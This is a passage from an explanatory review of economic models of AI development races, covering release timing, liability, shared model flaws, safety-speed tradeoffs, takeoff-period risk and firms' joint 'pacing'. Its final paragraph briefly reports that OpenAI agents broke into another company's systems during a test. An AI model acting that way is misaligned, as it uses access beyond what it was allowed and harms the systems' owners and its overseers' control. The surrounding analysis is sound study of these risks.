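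Low liability therefore accounts for most of the unsafe releases in this example. It raises the threshold from 9% to 33%, and rivalry adds another eight percentage points. Even if the first mover kept the whole market and the two models had identical flaws, rivalry could raise the threshold only to 50%. Other figures would give a different split, but rivalry doesn't have to be the main reason for releasing too early.

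In the basic model, competition divides the profits without reducing them. Choi and colleagues also tested a version in which competition lowers profits. This weakened each firm's incentive to release first, but it weakened the joint case for an early release even more. In the cases they examined where a race was the only equilibrium, the range of conditions that led to one grew.

### Whether different developers' models share flaws

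Shared flaws encourage a race because they make a firm with a safe model more likely to face a rival that also has one, and a head start is worth nothing if the rival's model fails. In the example, when one firm's model is safe, the chance that its rival's model is also safe is 60% if the dangers are independent and 80% if their correlation is 0.5.

There is some evidence that different developers' models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Possible causes include overlapping training data and similarities in the models' designs and in how they were trained to be helpful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies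 in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

These figures are not estimates of ρ. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the measured similarity depends on how similar we expect independent models to be, and on which models and questions we compare. For example, an election upset would produce similar errors even among forecasters who had nothing in common. A shared error in forecasting also isn't the same as a shared tendency to help with a cyberattack. The evidence makes a positive correlation plausible, but doesn't show whether it is high enough to cause a race.

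### Waiting for someone else to go first

Shared flaws can also make firms release later, because a firm can learn about its own model from a rival's release. Suppose each of two firms has a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. If the first firm's model causes a disaster, the chance that the second firm's model is dangerous rises to 70%. If the first model proves safe, the chance falls to 20%. The second firm learns this by waiting, while the first firm pays any liability.

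Each firm may then prefer to go second. Suppose the two models have exactly the same flaws, each has a 45% chance of being dangerous, the test catches 75% of dangerous models, and the first mover keeps only 60% of the market. As before, liability is 2 and the periods count equally.

| What the rival does | Firm's profit if it releases now | Firm's profit if it tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Tests first | −0.02 | 0.08 |
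| Releases now | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Testing first is better in both rows, so both firms wait and together earn about 0.16. If one had released immediately, they would have earned 0.20 together, but that firm would have made a small loss. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both wait "insufficient entry."

The firms are better off when one of them releases first, but society isn't always. If consumers gain as much as the firms and a disaster does society 4 units of harm, society is also better off when one firm releases first. If the harm is 20 units, society is better off when both firms wait.

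Firms are most likely to wait for each other when a rival's experience would tell them more than their own test, and when going first brings little extra market share. The chance of danger matters too. Suppose liability is 1, the two periods count equally and the first mover keeps 75% of the market. If firms settle on the better equilibrium whenever there are two, then:

- If the chance of danger is between 50% and 60%, a race is possible, depending on the quality of the test and the correlation.
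- If it is between 60% and about 73%, the firms may wait for each other too much.
- Above 73%, no firm wants to release in the first period, and competition makes no difference.

A firm may wait even when the two models' flaws are unrelated if its rival is likely to fail and leave the market, because the firm would then have all the customers to itself.

Choosing a remedy is harder because firms may either race to release or wait for each other. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first-mover advantage, for example by supporting open-weight models, and encouraging developers to use more varied methods so that their models share fewer flaws. A smaller first-mover advantage makes a race less likely, but at moderate levels of risk it can leave firms waiting for each other instead. If a disaster would do society great harm, waiting is usually less harmful than racing.

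### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

So far the firm and society have agreed on how likely the model is to be dangerous, but they may disagree. The lone firm with a liability of 10 should release untested only if it puts the chance of danger below 11%. If a regulator puts the chance at 15% but the firm puts it at 5%, the firm will release at once. To change the firm's decision, the regulator would have to raise liability to almost 24, more than the total damage of 20. If the firm put the chance at 10%, a liability of just over 11 would be enough. The regulator therefore can't choose the right liability without knowing what the firm believes.

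*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses this problem for a single developer that is at least as optimistic as the rest of society. Making the developer pay for damage after it happens works if everyone agrees about the risk and the developer can afford to pay, but fails if the developer expects less damage than society does.

A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the damage, can keep a harmful product off the market once the test results are in. But it can't get the size of the test right, because developers with different beliefs respond differently to the same tax. The regulator could correct for this by setting lower rates for more pessimistic developers, but developers would then have a reason to exaggerate their worries.

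In this model, a test means selling the product to a limited number of people and seeing what happens. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the risks, but it also does more harm while it lasts. Suppose that selling to a share s of the population reveals the risks with probability √s. Let R be the expected future gain from knowing the risks, divided by the expected immediate cost of selling to everyone. The best trial makes R√s − s as large as possible, which gives

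s = (R / 2)².

If R is 0.4 for society, the best trial covers 4% of the population. A developer that ignores much of the harm has a higher R, and if its R is 1.2, it will choose a trial that covers 36%. These values of R are invented, but a developer in this model always wants a trial at least as large as the one society would choose, so a big public trial is not in itself a sign of caution. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the tests take place inside the company and harm nobody, so the danger is too little testing.

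Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users in a trial, then use the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. Since every developer wants a trial at least as large as the limit, the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. If a release can't be undone, a trial is pointless, and the regulator should either allow or forbid the release. However, how well the policy works depends on the regulator's judgement. The model measures everyone's welfare using the regulator's estimate of the risk, so an overly pessimistic regulator would block useful products.

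Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. A limited release can also reduce harm directly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which attackers and defenders rely on the same AI model. If both get it at once, the defenders may have to keep working just to keep up with the attackers. Getting it first gives the defenders time to protect themselves. The developer chooses the length of this head start by weighing its benefit against the downside of delaying the full release.

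A compulsory waiting period with no test attached could do more harm than good. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, considers two rivals that must stop work on their models and then wait a fixed time before releasing them. If they would otherwise have released after eight months, a three-month wait leads each firm to stop work after five months to avoid falling behind its rival. Customers still get the models after eight months, but with three months' less work on quality and safety. This result assumes that nobody finds or fixes anything during the wait. Qi finds that a minimum standard works better, because a firm can't meet it by stopping work early.

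### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

A disaster caused by one firm could be large enough to ruin all of them. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this shared risk doesn't make firms more careful, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

In Tan's model, two rivals, which could be countries or companies, race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. The first to deploy ends the race and, in the simplest version, takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying and p the chance that deployment ends in ruin, which would cost each rival H. The leader's expected payoff is

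(1 − p)V − pH − I,

and the follower's is

−pH.

The expected cost of ruin, pH, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. It prefers to lead if

V > I / (1 − p).

Suppose deployment costs $9 billion, the chance of ruin is 10%, and ruin would cost each rival $1 trillion. A rival will deploy first if the prize is worth more than $10 billion. Compared with nobody deploying, the prize would have to be worth more than $121 billion to justify the risk to that rival alone, and more than $232 billion to justify the risk to both. Tan calls the range from $10 billion to $121 billion the "suicide region", because a rival will deploy for a prize in that range even though it expects to lose money. A worse disaster would widen the range. If ruin cost twice as much, the upper limit would rise to $232 billion while the lower one stayed at $10 billion.

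The cost of ruin cancels out because of what Tan assumes will happen if a firm holds back: its rival deploys at the same moment, with a system that is exactly as dangerous. Ruin is then equally likely either way, and the firm's decision affects only who gets the prize. To relax this assumption, let q be the chance of ruin if the firm waits. It now prefers to lead if

V > [I + (p − q)H] / (1 − p).

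The cost of ruin drops out only if p and q are equal.

| Chance of ruin if the firm leads | Chance of ruin if it waits | Prize needed if ruin costs each rival $1tn | Prize needed if ruin costs each rival $2tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10%: the rival deploys an equally risky system | $10bn | $10bn |
| 12%, because the firm has rushed | 10% | $33bn | $56bn |
| 10% | 5%: the rival tests for longer | $66bn | $121bn |
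| 10% | 0%: nobody deploys | $121bn | $232bn |
| 10% | 12%: the rival is more careless | None | None |

So Tan's result no longer holds if a firm's own haste adds to the risk. In the second row, rushing adds only two percentage points to the chance of ruin, but this more than triples the prize the firm needs, and a worse disaster now deters it more. The result holds exactly only when a rival is about to deploy anyway and would be no safer. A firm with a long lead could use the time to test, and the shared danger gives it a reason to. Tan similarly argues that a leader that can confirm through monitoring that its rival is far behind can go back to weighing the risks of its own deployment.

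The last row shows the opposite effect. A firm that believes it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In this example, the firm would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, because it thinks it is preventing a more dangerous deployment. If both firms are too optimistic about their own safety, each can believe it is the safer one, and fear of disaster then speeds up the race.

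Tan also assumes that the first deployment ends the race. AI companies usually release competing models, so one firm's release may add to the danger from a rival's model rather than replace it. If two models each carry an independent 10% chance of causing ruin, releasing both raises the total to 19%. A firm that cared about its own survival would take the extra nine percentage points into account. If the two models had exactly the same flaws, the second release would add no danger, and the harm from ruin would cancel out again.

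Tan predicts that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules, because it would change beliefs about how bad ruin would be and not the advantage of going first. This prediction depends on the same cancellation. In Choi and colleagues' model, a rival's accident can make a firm hold back without any new rules, because it suggests that the firm's own AI model has the same flaw and that the firm would have to pay for the damage.

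## How rivalry shifts resources from safety to speed

Long before AI developers in a race choose their release dates, each divides its staff and compute between making its next model more capable and making it safer. Economists studied such races before modern AI existed. In the early economic models, rushing wasted money but harmed nobody. Later models added the risk of harm.

### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, worked out how the number of rivals changes what firms spend on a patent race in which only the first to finish gets the prize. Each firm pays a sum at the start, which buys it a chance of h per year of finishing. Let W be the value of the prize, r the interest rate and a the combined yearly chance of all the firm's rivals. The firm's expected profit is

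W × h / (r + a + h) − spending.

A firm that spends more on developing an invention gains in two ways. The invention comes sooner, which also benefits the firms as a group, and the firm is more likely to get it before its rivals, which benefits the firm only at their expense. Because each firm counts both gains, the firms together spend more than they would if they decided jointly.

As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth $10 billion and the interest rate is 5%. A firm can spend $800 million for a 20% chance per year of winning the prize, and doubling that chance costs four times as much.

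| Firms in the race | Each firm spends | All firms spend | Average wait for the invention | Total the firms would jointly choose | Average wait at that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8bn | $0.8bn | 5.0 years | $0.8bn | 5.0 years |
| 2 | $1.2bn | $2.5bn | 2.0 years | $0.7bn | 3.8 years |
| 3 | $1.1bn | $3.2bn | 1.4 years | $0.6bn | 3.3 years |
| 4 | $0.9bn | $3.6bn | 1.2 years | $0.6bn | 3.0 years |

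Three firms competing for an invention spend five times as much as they would jointly choose, and get it about two years sooner. Beyond two firms, each extra rival makes every firm spend less, but the invention still arrives earlier, as Loury found. Firms also keep joining as long as they expect any profit, ignoring what they take from the others, so too many join.

Rivalry can make firms spend more than they would like without harming everyone else. If the invention in the example were worth about $100 billion to society, ten times the winner's prize, the three firms would be moving at the right speed. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) write in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* that competition in research speeds up innovation, but only "possibly beyond the socially optimal level".

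The argument also depends on a prize that only one firm can win. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) concludes that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the winner gets exclusive rights, but generally weakens it when rivals can independently make the same discovery and use it. AI developers sell similar models at the same time, so a race between them depends on some other reward for being early, such as the first-mover advantage in Choi and colleagues' model.

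### When safety slows a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

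A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity need only mean that losing is expensive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first may bring only a modest advantage, or because the disaster may threaten the wider economy.

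Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in skill and resources usually determine who wins, and a team gains little by reducing its safety effort.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount. For each unit of safety it gives up:

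- Its chance of winning rises by 1/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing is worth s × (1 − e), so each extra win gains it s × e.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster. This costs it 1/n.

The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

and if the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Each of the five expects to win less often, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach this point gradually, with each small cut in safety prompting the others to make another.

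### What rivals know about each other

The risk also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to make up for their lower capability, while strong teams don't need to.

If all capabilities are public, the leader can base its safety level, s, on the size of its lead, Δ. To match the leader's score, the second team would have to choose a safety level of s − Δ. Winning would be worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team gives up if Δ is at least s × e, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ / e and still win. With an enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 50% chance of disaster if its lead is 0.5 and a 90% chance if its lead is 0.1.

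The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
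| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Risk is always lowest when developers know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Making capabilities public usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when capability matters little and enmity between developers is low.

More teams usually mean more danger too. But in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

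Much of this depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a race that involves luck. They model two states developing a military technology, and the leader's odds of winning are

e^(m × lead),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and 98% if m is 20.

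When states then learn about a rival, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition is the stronger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. This reverses much of the earlier result.

They give the Manhattan Project as an example of how not knowing a rival's progress can encourage risk-taking. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

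Safety remains a problem even when luck helps decide who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser's safety work has a larger effect on the outcome. Safety is then a public good, so each state benefits from the other's work and has less reason to do its own. For AI companies, the danger of publishing test scores depends on whether a small lead wins most of the market.

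### Dividing a fixed budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Safety makes AGI less likely to lead to "doom", but delays its arrival.

In one model of the race to AGI, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. In Loury's model of a patent race, extra rivals increased total spending, and the waste was financial. In the AGI model the total is fixed, so any extra resources for speed are taken from safety.

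With enough firms, the race becomes so dangerous that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. Firms still race, Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), because a firm that stays out would also suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

For example, suppose five firms are racing to build AGI. AGI would be worth $100 billion to the winner if it went well, and doom would cost each firm its existing business, worth $50 billion. If the chance of doom is 70%, the winner's expected gain is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −$5 billion. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out still expects to lose $35 billion if another firm builds it. Staying in gives the firm a one-in-five chance of a prize with an expected value of $30 billion, and that chance is worth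 $6 billion.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model follows the same logic as Tan's, except that the risk grows with the number of firms, whereas Tan takes it as given. In the example, winning has a positive expected value as long as the chance of doom is below two-thirds. Above a critical number, firms therefore race for something they would prefer nobody had.

Giving every firm more chips always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra chips make AGI safer because firms use some of them for safety. Above it, they raise the chance of doom. Restricting compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and capability. It is hard to say whether frontier AI has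 more firms than the critical number, because the answer depends on how likely doom is.

The effect of rapid growth on safety may depend on how many developers share the investment. Putting more money into a few developers could make them safer, while spreading the same money over a dozen new ones would probably reduce safety.

### How much faster three developers race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race. In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its compute to safety research, chooses how much to allocate to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

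At full speed, half of the compute goes to capability research. The period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, such as humans losing control of an AI. A catastrophe at one developer ruins all three.

Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also exposes people for longer to dangerous models already in use. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. This gain outweighs the harm from longer exposure, so delay makes the period safer.

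A developer has to cut its research heavily to gain much time, because its compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.

A developer deciding whether to accept another month of delay weighs the payoff it would lose against the increase in its chance of survival. It would lose about 2.75% of its expected payoff: 0.25% because profits come later, and about 2.5% because a rival is more likely to become the commercial leader.

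If all three waited a month, the chance of survival might rise by, say, 6%. But if only one waits, it removes only its own third of the extra hazard, and survival rises by about 2%. That isn't enough to make up for 2.75%, so the developer doesn't wait. It would wait only if a month's delay by all three raised the chance of survival by more than 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%. In symbols, this hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

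where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these figures, a developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

If a common rule set the same research share for everyone, no developer would move ahead or fall behind. The only loss from a month's delay would be the 0.25%, which the developers would weigh against the whole reduction in hazard. They would therefore agree to wait as long as a month's delay raised the chance of survival by more than 0.25%.

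| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximises the developers' joint profit. It leaves out the public's losses from a catastrophe and customers' losses from waiting, so 69 months isn't an estimate of what would be best for society. A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

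The figures for two and four developers assume that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, each may do less research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers.

Making every developer spend more on safety helps less than one might expect. If all three developers have to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, those that are racing put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule, the same increase in safety spending would lower the chance only slightly, from 5.8% to 4.1%.

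Two of Gan's assumptions make the safety requirement look weak. Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns to safety compute, so five times as much makes researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast. Gan also assumes that developers earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they are willing to stop serving them altogether. A real company that needs revenue to pay for its chips couldn't do that, so it would have less room to speed up in response to the requirement.

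The compute that serves customers could be the best source of extra compute for safety. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a single developer whose regulator limits both the loss of service to customers and the delay to new capabilities. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule that Gan tested also cut capability research, but it lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. A developer with rivals, though, might lose customers if it gave them worse service.

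### The prize and the shared hazard

Two forces push the three developers to go faster than they would jointly choose. They compete for the prize, which is a form of business stealing, and each counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, which is an externality. Gan removes these forces one at a time.

| What drives the developers | Rise in the chance of survival they need to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
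|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between the full race (75%) and the common rule (6%). Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for 39% of the gap. The average of the contest's two shares is 65%.

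In this model, the contest between developers and their neglect of part of the hazard multiply each other's effects. A developer that falls behind in the contest loses 2.5% a month. Because it counts only a third of the hazard, survival has to rise three times as much to make up for that loss as it would if the developer counted all of it. Neither force alone leads to much research, so a policy that dealt with either one would remove most of the danger in the model, although removing the contest works better.

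A liability rule could in principle make developers take into account more of the risk their models create. But it would not change the competition between them, and a developer ruined by a catastrophe can't pay for the damage.

### Open publication and one developer's restraint

In Gan's model, developers would slow down to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings at once. They would then all work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

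A shared frontier would also remove the externality. A developer that gains a month by working alone gets the whole month but counts only a third of the added hazard. On a shared frontier, the same effort moves everyone forward by only a third of a month, and the developer still counts a third of the hazard. It therefore weighs its gain against the hazard in the same proportion as it would under a common rule.

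In practice, developers rarely publish so fully. If they publish late, they keep a head start in the meantime, and if they hold some research back, they have a private reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The model treats catastrophe as a loss of control, so it leaves out the risk that published capabilities could help people who want to do harm.

The risk falls much less if only one developer holds back. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three had the same limit. If one developer cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

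In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three developers slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main case is exactly on this boundary, so the model gives little guidance on how real rivals would respond if one developer slowed down slightly.

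A promise to slow down would also be hard to keep, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan doesn't expect the race to slow under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, however, each developer chooses one research share for the whole period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other.

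### What the numbers assume

The contest's large role in Gan's model follows partly from the assumption that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research. At that share, one more month of delay would raise the chance of survival by 8.3%, yet the developers don't slow down further. Impatience and the externality explain why they would turn down an improvement of up to 0.75%, and Gan sets the strength of the contest to explain the rest.

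The contest therefore accounts for 94% of the difference between the two hurdles, 8.25% and 0.25%, because the method allows for no other explanation. If real developers spend half of their compute on research for other reasons, the model overstates the contest's effect. For example, they might expect better AI models to bring in more revenue straight away, or think that the danger is small.

The outcome also depends on how much a lead matters, which Gan does not estimate from data on AI companies. If a lead mattered half as much, the developers would use 8% of their compute for research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would use 95%, and the chance would be 81%.

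The figures for the danger are also judgements. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed rules for slowing AI development in the United States. In the same example, the risk is about 40% if the government caps it and outside assessors check each company. Gan uses that figure to work out how much safety researchers learn in a month. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

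If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the race is still much riskier than the common rule, which lowers the chance to 3.8%. But the contest now explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the externality now explains the larger share.

If the chance of disaster in a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, impatience and the externality alone are enough to make developers spend more than half of their compute on capability research, even if speed has no effect on who wins the prize. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger from AI are 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the figure for this model should be higher than these estimates because it applies only to a full-speed takeoff.

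## Whether rivals can slow down together

In most of the race models so far, each developer chooses once. A real developer that slows down in March can speed up again in April if its rivals haven't followed. A race with repeated choices can therefore end differently from one with a single choice, because each developer can respond to what its rivals have just done.

A developer risks less by testing for longer if it expects its rivals to do the same. In 2026 people in the industry began to call this kind of restraint "pacing", which means holding capability growth to a speed that safety work can match. Pacing is milder than a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety and compares a pause to braking and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car.

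### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. The firms face no danger while both are at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, both face a risk of disaster that can grow as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

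Until then, each firm's profit is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.2 per period. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow at 0.1. Suppose also that the firms start level, right on the threshold, that they discount future profits at 0.3 per period, and that the hazard anywhere above the threshold is 0.15, or about a 14% chance of disaster per period. A stream of profits that starts at 1 is then worth

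1 / (discount rate + hazard − growth rate).

If both firms pace, the outcome is worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5 to each, and if both race, it is worth 1 / (0.3 + 0.15 − 0.2) = 4.

| Firm's choice | Value if the rival always paces | Value if the rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Always pace | 5 | 2 |
| Always race | 10 | 4 |

If the firms chose only once, each would race, because racing is worth more whatever the rival does. Each would get 4, but would have got 5 if both had slowed down.

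If the firms can watch each other, one can start racing as soon as the other does. The firm that raced first then never builds up a lead and gets 4 instead of 10, so each firm does better to keep pacing, even without a contract.

### When pacing is possible

Joint pacing pays more than joint racing when

hazard > (1 − g) × (α − β).

The right side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in the example. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as under the rising hazard.

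Even with a hazard above 0.1, pacing is an equilibrium only if each firm expects the other to respond to a breakaway. As the table shows, a firm whose rival paced unconditionally would race and collect 10. In the paper's main pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits if the gap is small enough. A harsher rule, under which both firms race forever after any departure from pacing, would also sustain it.

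A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, because its rival's progress goes on eating into its profits. The cost is (1 − g) × α, or 0.25 in the example. There are therefore three possible outcomes:

- **Only racing.** If the effective hazard is below 0.1, both firms prefer the race, and no equilibrium of the kind the paper focuses on keeps them pacing forever.
- **Racing or pacing.** Between 0.1 and 0.25, both are equilibria. The firms would rather pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.
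- **Only pacing.** Above 0.25, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.05 and 0.125, and a hazard of 0.15 would rule out permanent racing. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience, if the hazard grows with distance, because the worst danger then comes later in the race. Stronger business stealing makes trust more important. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.6, joint progress is worth as much as before, but the middle range widens, running from 0.1 to 0.4.

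If the two firms in the example had started above the threshold, they would pause for about one period to let safety catch up, but they would race if catching up took longer than that.

A leading firm has to guess whether its rival will also slow down. Suppose the leader is on the threshold, and its rival would need one period at full speed to catch up if the leader slowed down. Racing on is worth 4 times the leader's current profit. Slowing down is worth 4.4 times that profit if the rival then slows down too, but only 3.7 times if the rival keeps racing. Restraint by one developer also worked poorly in Gan's model, achieving only about a quarter of what a common limit did.

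All these boundaries are based on the firms' profits, and the public might want the firms to slow down at a much lower hazard. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same rate however much the firms spend on it, so it can show when they would give testers more time, but not whether they would pay for more tests.

### Hidden progress

Rivals can respond only to what they see, and a developer may use its best AI system internally for months before releasing it. In another version of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, after a fixed lag. One firm can then race in secret while its rival is still going slowly. By the time the rival notices and speeds up, the first firm's lead is permanent.

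In the example, with a hazard of 0.15 and a lag of L periods, breaking away is worth

10 − 6 × e^(−0.1L).

With no lag, the value of secret racing is 4, as before. It reaches 5, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 1.8 periods, and secret racing is the better choice at any longer lag. With a higher hazard, pacing remains the better choice at longer lags.

| Hazard per period | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
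|---|---|
| 0.05 | Pacing is impossible |
| 0.12 | 0.7 periods |
| 0.15 | 1.8 periods |
| 0.20 | 4.6 periods |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

In this version, joint racing also remains an equilibrium no matter how high the hazard is, though under a less demanding definition of equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

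The version with a lag assumes that a model is dangerous only after deployment. But the OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. If unreleased models are dangerous too, secrecy hides some of the danger as well as a developer's lead.

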